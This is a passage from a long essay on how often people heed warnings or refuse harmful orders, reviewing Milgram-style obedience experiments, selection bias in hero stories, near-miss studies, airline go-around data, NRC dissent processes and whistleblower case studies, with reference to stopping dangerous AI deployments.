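People in charge get so many warnings that they have a reasonable excuse for ignoring them. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had intercepted a request from Tokyo for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. In hindsight it looks like preparation for the attack of December 1941, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter called the useful information signals and the rest noise, and argued that the signals stood out only once people knew what had happened.

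False alarms can also lead people to doubt later warnings that are true. On the morning of the attack, an American destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, waited for confirmation because he had received so many mistaken submarine reports.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy argue in *Warnings* (2017) that decision-makers can judge warnings better by looking at who gives them. They call the people worth hearing Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. A typical Cassandra is a proven expert who argues from data, questions what colleagues take for granted, feels personally responsible and is visibly anxious, often to the point of being hard to work with. They also list features of the warning, its audience and its critics that make people more likely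 to dismiss it wrongly, such as the lack of a precedent.

They drew these marks from people who had been right, such as Harry Markopolos, who told regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and Ivor van Heerden, who warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. The book has no matching group of anxious, data-driven experts who turned out to be wrong. Its later chapters apply the marks to warnings about the future, including Yudkowsky's about AI, but those warnings can't be used to test the marks until the outcomes are known.

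Some people who fit the description have given warnings that proved wrong. Meredith Whitney, one of the book's successful warners, became famous for seeing trouble at Citigroup in 2007. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing on that scale followed. Camarda fits the description almost perfectly, including the persistence that Wise says made him "too annoying to ignore", and he was wrong about the re-entry route.

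The marks may still be useful despite the two counterexamples, but nobody can tell how useful without a proper comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 serious warnings are true, and that 90% of the true warners and 20% of the mistaken ones have the marks. An official who listened only to people with the marks would hear 18 true warnings and 196 false ones, so about 8% of them would be right. That is four times better than choosing at random, but still about eleven false alarms for each real danger. Clarke and Eddy's cases provide some evidence about the 90% but none about the 20%, on which most of the result depends.

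Whether 8% is good enough depends on how much would be lost by acting. If heeding a warning would fully prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever that loss is less than 8% of the expected damage. A month's delay to inspect some valves easily meets that standard when seven lives and a shuttle are at stake. Replacing Orion's heat shield, or flying the capsule again without a crew, would have cost much more, so the decision depended on whether the true risk was nearer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, which no one could learn from a safe landing.

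## Experiments on refusing orders and on learning from selected stories

Historical records seldom show how many people received the same order and carried it out. Psychologists can count them in a laboratory by giving every volunteer the same objectionable order. Such experiments mostly measure *b*, the probability that a person who notices something wrong objects. In other experiments, volunteers see a hand-picked set of cases and then state what they believe or bet on it. These experiments help show whether hero stories lead people to expect a refusal.

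### Milgram's 65%

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer, the "teacher," tested a "learner" and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm phrases, and ended the session only if he still refused after the fourth. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch, according to the British Psychological Society.

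Social Science Space (2014) points out that Milgram ran 23 variants, each with 20 or 40 people and its own script, and that obedience varied with the script. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 variants in which full obedience meant giving the maximum shock and found that 43.6% of 740 people did so. Most of these volunteers therefore refused at some point, although the average depends on which variants Milgram ran.

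Obedience has not obviously declined since Milgram's experiments. In a Polish partial replication, 90% of participants went to the highest shock level, though that level was much lower than Milgram's highest. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2025 experiment by Grzyb and colleagues that found obedience close to what Milgram found, regardless of where the experiment took place or how the experimenters justified it.

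*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the psychologists David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-examined 136 of Milgram's audio recordings. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to follow a sequence: read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Nobody who went to 450 volts followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming and could not have heard it. The people who quit had broken it in 30.6% of their sequences before stopping. This difference may be partly because violations became more common as the protests grew louder, and the quitters left before the end.

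The reanalysis doesn't change the 65%, since all these people pressed the last switch. But it weakens the common explanation that they carried on because they believed in the science. They stopped running the memory test properly but kept up the one part that seemed to hurt someone, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect that his silence made the volunteers feel trapped. The recordings cannot show what anyone felt, so anxiety or forgetfulness could also explain the lapses.

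Blunt commands worked badly. Kaposi writes in *‘Please continue’* that volunteers quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude. In *Shock treatment*, a restaging of the experiment with professional actors as the teachers, almost everyone refused after hearing "you have no other choice, you must continue". The managers at Thiokol stopped listening to Boisjoly without ordering him to be quiet. A story about a man who defies a direct order may prepare people for a kind of pressure that is easier to resist than a polite request to carry on.

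Some volunteers objected but then obeyed. The British Psychological Society describes a study of the recordings in which Hollander found that 19% of the people who completed the experiment had tried at least once to stop it, compared with 98% of those who defied the experimenter. The 19% were overruled dissenters, but unlike the Thiokol engineers, any of them could have ended the session by refusing often enough.

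Others may not have seen any danger. Hollander and a colleague, Turowetz, also listened to interviews that Milgram's team had recorded with 91 participants. Just under 60% of the obedient ones said they had been following instructions, but the British Psychological Society reports that most doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. If they believed that, their obedience is weak evidence of what they would do when the harm was real. But people who have just given a stranger what looked like dangerous shocks have a strong motive to say they never believed in them.

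### What makes people refuse

Later experiments replaced the shocks with a request that was plainly unethical but less violent. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012), an experimenter asked each of 149 students to write a message persuading fellow students to join a risky sensory deprivation study whose dangers he meant to hide. Of the students, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him to a higher authority. The researchers found no significant differences in personality between the three groups.

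Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, used much the same request in Palermo but made the experimenter more obviously callous. He said that earlier participants had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, that he had forbidden some of them to leave, and that he cared more about his career than about a person's safety. The researchers then varied what else happened to the students, with 100 people in each version.

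| What the student experienced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| Only the request | 21% |
| The experimenter mentioned that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| The student had just turned down a professor who wanted false testimony against a colleague | 42% |
| Complying also meant attending a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students, in fact actors, refused in the same room | 76% |

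Whether the Palermo students refused depended most on whether others refused too. Milgram had found the same effect in a variant of his experiment, where 90% of volunteers joined fellow teachers who rebelled. But some of the Palermo students who refused had no moral objection. Two said they would have written the message if the others had not opposed it, and another thought the research valuable but did not want to go to the meetings. Students who scored low on authoritarianism were also somewhat more likely to refuse.

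In some experiments, most people refuse. When Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to a man each time he failed a task, only 30% continued to the end. But a person who refuses partway through an escalating series has already obeyed several times. Refusing late is still useful when harm builds up gradually, but a shuttle launch can't be undone, so only refusing at the first request would help.

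The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar wanted more people to refuse orders so that she could study what happens in the brain when they do. In her earlier experiments, only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed, 21 of them to spare another person. For *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021), she recruited 180 people in pairs, who took turns giving each other mildly painful shocks on her orders and so knew the pain was real. She tested six variants of the experiment with 30 people in each, and the number who said they had deliberately disobeyed ranged from 8 to 24.

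The lowest figure came from a variant in which Caspar gave a scientific reason for the orders, paid €0.05 for each shock, and let people decide freely in a separate round. With no reason and no payment, 24 of 30 disobeyed. Across the variants, giving a reason cut the share of shock orders that people refused from 43% to 20%, and payment cut it from 45% to 25%. The free round probably made obedience easier too, because some volunteers said it had given them enough freedom to accept orders in the other round.

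These figures count anyone who deliberately refused some of the orders, so they are not comparable with Milgram's count of people who stopped altogether. Caspar also thinks that the variants with the most disobedience are the least realistic, because refusing an authority usually has bad consequences outside the laboratory. Almost all her volunteers knew about Milgram's experiments, but this does not seem to have been the main reason for their decisions, since the same knowledge had not made her 800 earlier volunteers disobedient.

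Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, tested 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, using a similar task in a brain scanner. Every cadet refused at least one order to give a shock. In the two parts of the experiment, 62% and 66% refused on at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% and 71% of a civilian group. Six cadets refused more than 90% of the time. Cadets may be more obedient than civilians, but the gap may also be because they had to give their €0.05 per shock to a charity of their choice, so refusing meant less money for a good cause.

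The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they did not have to follow the instructions. They added this because nobody had disobeyed in their pilot studies, where participants thought refusing would spoil the research. Explicit permission may therefore make a large difference when refusing costs a few cents. It didn't help on the eve of the Challenger launch, when nobody took up Reinartz's invitation to speak.

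The low rates may also understate the chance that someone stops a bad decision, because one refuser may be enough. If 21% of people would refuse and five people, deciding independently, all had to agree, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%. By that calculation, expecting someone to say no seems fairly reasonable.

But people do not decide independently. The Palermo students mostly followed the two rebels, and in Caspar's pairs the second person tended to behave like the first (their refusal rates had a correlation of 0.51). If everyone waits for someone else to refuse first, a group of five may be little more likely to produce a refusal than one person alone, and that refusal could still be overruled.

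### Predicted and actual refusal

People consistently expect more refusals than these experiments produce. Before Milgram ran his experiments, psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1% of volunteers would go to the last switch, according to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*. Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo described their request to a separate group of 138 people, and 4% thought they would comply, whereas 77% of the students who faced the experimenter did. In Palermo, 86% of the students who read a description said they would refuse, but 21% of those who received the request did.

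Some of this difference comes from the question itself, since, as Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge, asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong with the situation. People reading about a callous researcher also don't have him standing there, waiting for a message. These two factors might account for a few of the missing refusals, but hardly for a gap of 65 percentage points.

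Philip Mazzocco, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and his colleagues tested whether learning the real result would correct such predictions. In 2025 they reported on 414 adults who read a description of Milgram's experiment and marked the switch at which they thought they would stop. Half had first read that 65% of the original participants went to the end. This did not significantly change people's predictions about themselves, according to the abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. On average they expected to stop at about switch 7 of 30, or 105 volts, and thought the average person would stop at about switch 12, The Jerusalem Post reports. If 65% of Milgram's participants reached switch 30, the real average was at least about 20, even if everyone else stopped at the first switch.

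One reason for caution is that the study's materials, *Basic Instructions for Participants*, listed all four of the experimenter's phrases and explained that he would end the session after a fourth refusal. Milgram's volunteers did not know how often they would have to refuse or what would happen if they did, so refusing must have seemed easier to the people who only read about it.

Learning the 65% figure did raise people's predictions of how far others would go. This is the more encouraging result, because people who expect "someone" to stop a dangerous AI deployment are usually predicting what others will do. Telling them how often people actually refuse may correct that prediction. The same information would be less useful to an engineer who is sure that she would speak up herself.

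None of these groups needed to hear about a heroic refusal to overestimate how many people would refuse. Some doubtless knew such stories already, but most people also like to think well of themselves and do not imagine the pressure vividly enough. Hero stories could add to this existing optimism, or be popular because they match it.

### Betting on hand-picked successes

To measure the effect of selected stories, researchers have to show them to some people and not to others. Lifchits and colleagues did this with stories about companies. They asked 1,650 people recruited online to bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a college dropout, was more likely to build a start-up worth over a billion dollars.

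Before betting, one group saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated. Another group saw the same five companies with co-founders who had dropped out. For Spotify, for instance, the graduate was Martin Lorentzon and the dropout was Daniel Ek. Because the companies were the same, the lists gave no evidence about which kind of founder does better. A third group saw no examples.

The researchers told both groups how they had chosen the companies and that plenty of successful founders had the opposite background, and asked questions to check that people understood the selection. They also said that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis included only the 1,317 people who answered all the checks correctly.

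Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts. Most people were at least fairly confident, including 85% of those who had seen graduates and 78% of those who had seen dropouts. Many made up explanations to match, such as that finishing college takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

The examples swayed people even though they had been warned very clearly about the selection. Lifchits and colleagues think that real success stories probably have a stronger effect, because they have a vivid plot and come without the warnings. But the effect may also be weaker outside the experiment. Participants had to choose between two founders, so a slight change of mind could change their bet. They also had little reason to think hard, because the bonus for a correct bet was a dollar and the researchers set the odds of winning at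 1 in 500, which made it worth a fifth of a cent on average.

The 55-point gap is also between groups that saw opposite sets of stories. Nothing usually keeps someone who hears about Petrov from hearing an opposite story too, so the group that saw no examples is a better comparison. In that group, 47% bet on the graduate. Graduate stories raised that figure by 40 points, and dropout stories lowered it by 15. A selected story can evidently have a large or modest effect, depending on what people were ready to believe.

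The bet about founders also differs from the question about refusals because it concerned which feature goes with success, not how often start-ups succeed. The equivalent for nuclear crises would be asking whether calm officers prevent more wars than nervous ones. People might draw the wrong lesson about calmness from Petrov's story and still know that few officers would have done what he did.

*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) uses an investment game to study selection neglect, the habit of treating the cases one sees as if they represented all cases. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. Each investor sees only one of the dice. Investors also see how earlier projects turned out, but only those that somebody chose to invest in.

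Suppose an investor's die shows 5. The project succeeds only if the other two dice add up to at least 17, which happens 10% of the time. Now suppose the earlier investors saw one of those other dice and went ahead only when it showed 8 or more. Among the projects in their record where the current investor's die would have shown 5, 30% succeeded. An investor who trusts the record would think success is three times as likely as it is.

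The participants knew the rules and could in principle have worked this out, but most relied heavily on the record and invested too often. In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with stated odds, which let them separate mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk. They classified an overwhelming majority of participants as at least partly naive about the selection. A simpler selection process reduced the error but did not remove it.

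They also found that the error grew when an unbiased computer replaced one of every three human players. The computer chose better projects, which made the visible record look even more favourable to the other players. The error disappeared when the current investor could recognise the features that had persuaded the earlier one to invest.

A similar remedy might work for hero stories. A reader who knows about Petrov's civilian education and the suspiciously small number of missiles on his screen can ask whether an AI company's staff would have any such advantage. Knowing such details would probably help more than a general warning that famous cases are unusual, since Lifchits and colleagues' participants were misled despite a similar warning.

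### Near misses that reassure and near misses that frighten

Petrov's story is about a near miss as well as a refusal, and near misses can make people feel safer than they should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which chance prevented the failure. People rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the successful one.

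In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Hero stories could have the same effect. Someone might say that most officers would have passed the alarm up the chain of command, yet still feel vaguely reassured by Petrov's story. A survey that collected only percentages would not detect that reassurance.

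Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People became less careful if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, reports similar results and notes that nobody had yet tested how groups make such decisions. She also describes a study of evacuation in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. The study found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the next warning.

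*Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, calls the same near miss "resilient" if people credit good prevention and "vulnerable" if they credit dumb luck. It says most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens.

Saying "one man saved the world" credits a person, so it is likely to encourage the reassuring interpretation. The Petrov Day ceremony, with its flame and heap of paper, is clearly meant to encourage the frightening one. If the results of these experiments apply here, how people tell the story matters at least as much as whether it is about a hero. However, the experiments measured how people judge a hazard, not how likely they think it is that somebody will intervene.

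### Stories as moral examples

Defenders of hero stories can accept all this and reply that the stories are not forecasts. Lifchits and colleagues describe a similar defence of business books, which readers may treat as fables that prompt them to think about what matters. Stories about refusal could even raise *b*, if people who admire Petrov become more likely to refuse. An expectation that was too high when people formed it might then be a little closer to the truth.

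Some evidence suggests that good examples change behaviour. In *Elevation Leads to Altruistic Behavior* (2010), Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people who had watched a moving film about someone's good deed later spent about twice as long helping with a tedious task as people who had watched a comedy or a neutral film. Hyemin Han and colleagues (2017) found that stories about attainable good deeds got more students to do voluntary work than stories about extraordinary ones. In school classes, examples from the pupils' own peers worked better than historical figures. An engineer who got a launch postponed by a month might therefore be a better model than Petrov. But neither study shows that stories produce refusals, because helping is easier than defying a superior.

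The Palermo experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a story. Some students heard the experimenter mention an earlier refusal, which was in effect a very short story about someone who said no. Of these students, 26% refused, compared with 21% of those who heard no such mention, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 17. The story had no name, no danger and no happy ending, and a fuller one might have more effect. Caspar has suggested showing volunteers a documentary about disobedience before the experiment, but she did not test this.

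Even a real rise of that size would not justify much optimism. Five points on top of 21 is an increase of about a quarter. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented decisions, raising *b* by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5, would increase the share that someone stops from 6% to 7.5%. That is still far below what someone would expect if they took the most popular stories at face value.

The stories might also discourage people from acting. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too. Some people who learn from Petrov's story that somebody always steps in may leave it to somebody else, though the story could have the opposite effect if they learn that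 everything depended on one man.

None of these experiments tested whether hearing about Petrov or Arkhipov changes people's estimates of how often officers refuse, so the claim that such stories inflate expectations rests on analogy with experiments about founders, dice and hurricanes. Researchers could easily test it directly. They could give one group the two Soviet stories, another the Challenger story and a third something unrelated, then ask everyone how many of 100 people in such a position would object and how many of the objections would succeed. They would need at least two versions of Petrov's story, one that credits him and one that emphasizes how close war came. They should also ask people how safe they feel and what they would do themselves, since a story could raise some of these answers and lower others.

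## Counts and surveys that include ordinary cases

Laboratory orders are artificial, and people risk little by refusing them. Measuring a stop rate at work requires a record of every occasion when someone should have stopped, including those that ended well. Airlines have such a record for landings. Flight recorders log each approach whether or not anyone on board noticed a problem or spoke up, so analysts don't have to rely on inquiries or memory.

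### Landings that crews should have abandoned

An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply, off its path or not yet set up for landing. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4% of all approaches. Crews went around in only about 3% of the unstable ones.

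That 3% is a stop rate, the whole product *a* × *b* × *c*, for approaches that break the rules. The rate is probably higher for approaches that are actually dangerous, because pilots who had gone around were more likely than those who had landed to report wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Most pilots who had continued remembered a normal landing. Going around has its own risks, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, in one of every ten go-arounds. Many pilots thought their airline's criteria were unrealistic, and the Foundation proposed revising its own guidelines partly because they might lead crews to abandon approaches that carried very little risk.

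The Foundation estimates that going around (abandoning the landing) could have prevented 83% of the accidents in which an aircraft left the runway. Fear of management explains little of the reluctance to go around, because only 3 to 7% of the pilots surveyed said their company reprimanded people for it. Between 43 and 50% said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches. Crews usually continue the landing even though the rules support a pilot who wants to stop.

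To find out why, the researchers asked 2,340 pilots to recall their last unstable approach or go-around. They randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other, which made the comparison less likely to reflect only differences between the pilots themselves. Those who had landed remembered the situation as much less risky. That suggests a low *a*, if noticing a danger means recognising it as a danger and not just reading the instruments. But 41 to 46% of them also said the crew had discussed going around.

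The pilots differed most on whether anyone had urged the crew to go around. Of those describing a go-around, 56% remembered someone doing so, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. We can combine these answers with the 3% rate to roughly estimate what happens in 1,000 unstable approaches.

| | Crew went around | Crew landed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone urged a go-around** | 17 | 126 | 143 |
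| **Nobody did** | 13 | 844 | 857 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

On these figures, someone called for a go-around in about 14% of unstable approaches, which is an estimate of *a* × *b*. The crew then went around in 17 of 143 cases and landed in the rest, so *c* is about 12%. That is about eight times the rate when nobody called for a go-around, which was 1.5%.

These estimates are shaky because they combine flight data with memories, and pilots who went around may remember a colleague's prompt more readily than pilots who ignored one. People probably also speak up more when an approach is worse, so the prompt may be only part of the reason pilots go around. But unless the survey is badly wrong, most unstable approaches continue because nobody calls for a go-around, and the stop rate would rise only to about 16% if every captain listened.

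Pilots do not comply at the same 3% rate everywhere. In private, a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews complied nearly every time, while others that tracked compliance reported 3 to 5%. Outsiders could not check these claims, and airlines define instability differently, but definitions alone would be hard put to explain so wide a gap. The report found that managers mostly paid the problem little attention. It recommended automatic alerts, compliance targets, and a follow-up without punishment each time a crew lands from an unstable approach.

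### What cockpit recordings add

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the board had held the crew at least partly responsible. It lists 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to catch or challenge a colleague's mistake. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers, who rank below captains, made 54 of the 70 failures.

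The investigators could not tell whether the junior pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet, so the study doesn't separate *a* from *b*. It also can't give a rate for ordinary flights, because every case in it ended badly.

The study is more useful for showing which errors go unchallenged. Nobody challenged 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned, compared with 11 of the 73 procedural slips, such as skipping a checklist. The NTSB thought that a first officer might fear seeming to question the captain's authority. Most of the unchallenged decisions were also failures to act. Unlike a launch order, a failure to act has no definite moment for objecting, so a first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to correct the mistake.

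One comparison in the study does use ordinary flights. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so the captain is at the controls on about half of all flights. In the accidents, it was more than 80%. Captains may take over when conditions are difficult, which would bias the comparison, but the captain was also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the investigators considered least affected by this kind of bias. If the true share were half, 13 or more would occur about once in 270 samples. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from this result. We would expect this pattern if first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers, but captains who were flying also had to make decisions at the same time, which slows decisions down.

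A larger study suggests that silence is only part of the problem. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that someone in the crew mentioned a hazard in all but two. They counted any remark about any danger, including remarks by the captain and remarks that came too late to help, such as "Lot of birds here". The NTSB had asked whether anyone challenged a particular mistake, so the two findings are compatible.

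The same researchers coded how colleagues responded within the next three turns of the conversation. In 82 accidents every response they could classify was favourable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings. On one cargo flight an engineer warned twice about low airspeed, but the others were busy looking for a light that marked the way to the runway, and the aircraft stalled. Colleagues listened to captains better than to juniors. Juniors spoke up less on flights where people listened badly, which supports the earlier point that *b* depends on *c*. However, listening accounted for less than 5% of the variation.

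Noort and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people typically raised 44% of their safety concerns, though that research relied heavily on laboratory tasks, simulators and imagined situations. The figure is an estimate of *b* alone, and it is fairly high. People are probably more willing to mention a hazard than to insist that a superior stop.

### Did training in speaking up help?

From the early 1980s airlines introduced crew resource management, which trains junior crew to question decisions and captains to invite and use their advice. In the accident transcripts, listening improved after 1981. Noort and colleagues had predicted that speaking up would become more common, but it became less common. They concluded that the training had been partly effective, and only in countries where people defer less to rank.

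Selection on the outcome could explain the fall. If training prevented accidents by teaching crews to speak up, the flights that avoided an accident would be missing from the accident files. The fall alone therefore doesn't show whether the training worked.

Some failures persisted. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not used the training's principles correctly. Before a 1994 crash in Charlotte that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it.

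Incident reports are a better source than accident reports because they include events that a crew brought under control. In the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) studied 412 incidents and found that when colleagues listened to a concern, the team regained its understanding of the situation and the incident was less severe. This supports training the listeners as well as the speakers. Incident reports still leave out flights where a brief remark prevented a reportable event. The go-around rate does include those flights, and it stayed about as low as ever for years after the training became routine.

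### Asking the whole workforce

Most workplaces have nothing like a flight recorder, so researchers survey employees. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, regularly asks thousands of workers about misconduct, such as lying to customers or breaking safety rules. In 2013, 41% of its American respondents had seen misconduct in the past year, 63% of those had reported it, and 21% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figures were 49%, 86% and 79%.

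The share who report estimates *b*, and even the lower figure is far above the 9% of students who reported the unethical experimenter to a higher authority. But behaviour is unlikely to have changed so much in seven years, so changes in who answered, or in what they counted as reporting and retaliation, probably account for some of the difference. People also like to remember having done the right thing, and telling a supervisor about a padded expense claim takes less courage than opposing a launch. Such surveys cannot estimate *a*, because employees can't report having missed something.

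A survey of one safety agency is more directly relevant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, regularly asks its whole staff about speaking up, and nearly 80% typically answer. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published survey results from an internal study. In 2015, 77% of the staff said it was safe to speak up at the agency, but only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of a colleague who got a negative reaction in the past year.

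Lochbaum, who called the figures totally unacceptable, was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The figures measure willingness to raise concerns, so they are at best indirect evidence about *b*, since a frightened employee may still object and a confident one may never have had a reason to. But if almost a third of the people whose job is nuclear safety cannot say that they feel free to raise any concern, even an organisation that asks for dissent is likely to have some silent doubters.

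### A formal process for disagreeing

The NRC asks for dissent in writing. Staff can refuse to endorse a draft decision, which starts the non-concurrence process. They can also file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. A panel normally reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that newly studied earthquake faults might shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The agency rejected his argument and his appeal. The plant has run safely since, but that is little evidence against his warning, because such earthquakes are rare.

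NRC (2014) counted 28 such opinions since 2004, two or three a year, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions annually. The NRC had decided 24 of them but did not say how many had changed its position, so these figures don't give a value for *c*. It publishes summaries of the decisions, so an outsider could try to count the changes.

Instead the NRC asked the people who had filed them, but only the 12 who still worked there, which excluded anyone who had left after a bad experience. Nine replied, and all nine said that management had heard their views. Seven said the process had added value to the final decision, though this doesn't mean the decision went their way, and six had received an award. In the agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process, 18% worried that it could affect their careers, and 46% were unsure whether it could.

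Lochbaum also obtained the results of a 2016 survey of filers, in which 100% reported negative consequences, though he acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent. Neither survey of filers is large enough to show how often the agency punishes dissent.

In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) described two outcomes the NRC had to avoid. An employee might have a sound objection and never raise it (a failure at *b*), or raise it and see nothing change (a failure at *c*). Harrison's interviews suggested that the second leads to the first, because people who think the process is ineffective are less inclined to use it. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* had similarly reported that the process was "not viewed as effective".

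Harrison also wrote that the number of disagreements staff settle informally "is not measurable". The formal cases are the disputes that staff could not settle that way, so even a complete count of their outcomes would probably understate how often objections at the NRC succeed.

Hearing objections also takes time. People who had filed them mostly complained to Harrison's team that the process was ineffective, while the managers who decided them mostly complained that it was inefficient. The pressure for speed has continued. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wrote that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources", and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* describes a revision meant to shorten each case. Quicker answers might encourage people to object, but a less thorough review might make objections easier to dismiss. Unless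 the agency counts outcomes, it will have trouble telling which has happened.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

When an internal process fails, some people report the problem outside the organisation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

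Of the 30 people, 17 (57%) suffered retaliation, and up to three more may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but information is missing. The most common forms were harassment and unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% and helped those of 17 to 30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

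Cases drawn at random from a selective list are still unrepresentative. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people who "tipped successfully", and they cite Geddes's paper on choosing cases by their outcome. They wanted to include reports that had no effect and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but such cases seldom become public. They tried to compensate by recording failed attempts that preceded a success and noting colleagues who had stayed silent. These details help explain how individual cases unfolded, but they don't replace the missing cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate *a*, *b* or *c*.

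Fame distorts the other figures. Beri and Baker think 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, since a named person makes a better news story. The retaliation figure could be too high, because punishment makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because punishment silences some people before they succeed. The two surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, at 21% and 79%, fall on either side of that figure, so they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

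Beri and Baker cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people whose information leads to large penalties, as an example of tips mostly failing. In its 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is not *c* either, because two people sent more than half of the tips, many others were unfounded or too vague to use, and awards usually come years after the tip. A tip can also lead to a penalty too small to qualify for an award.

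### Estimating what nobody reported

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had good reason to check the old books carefully, as did investors, regulators and journalists.

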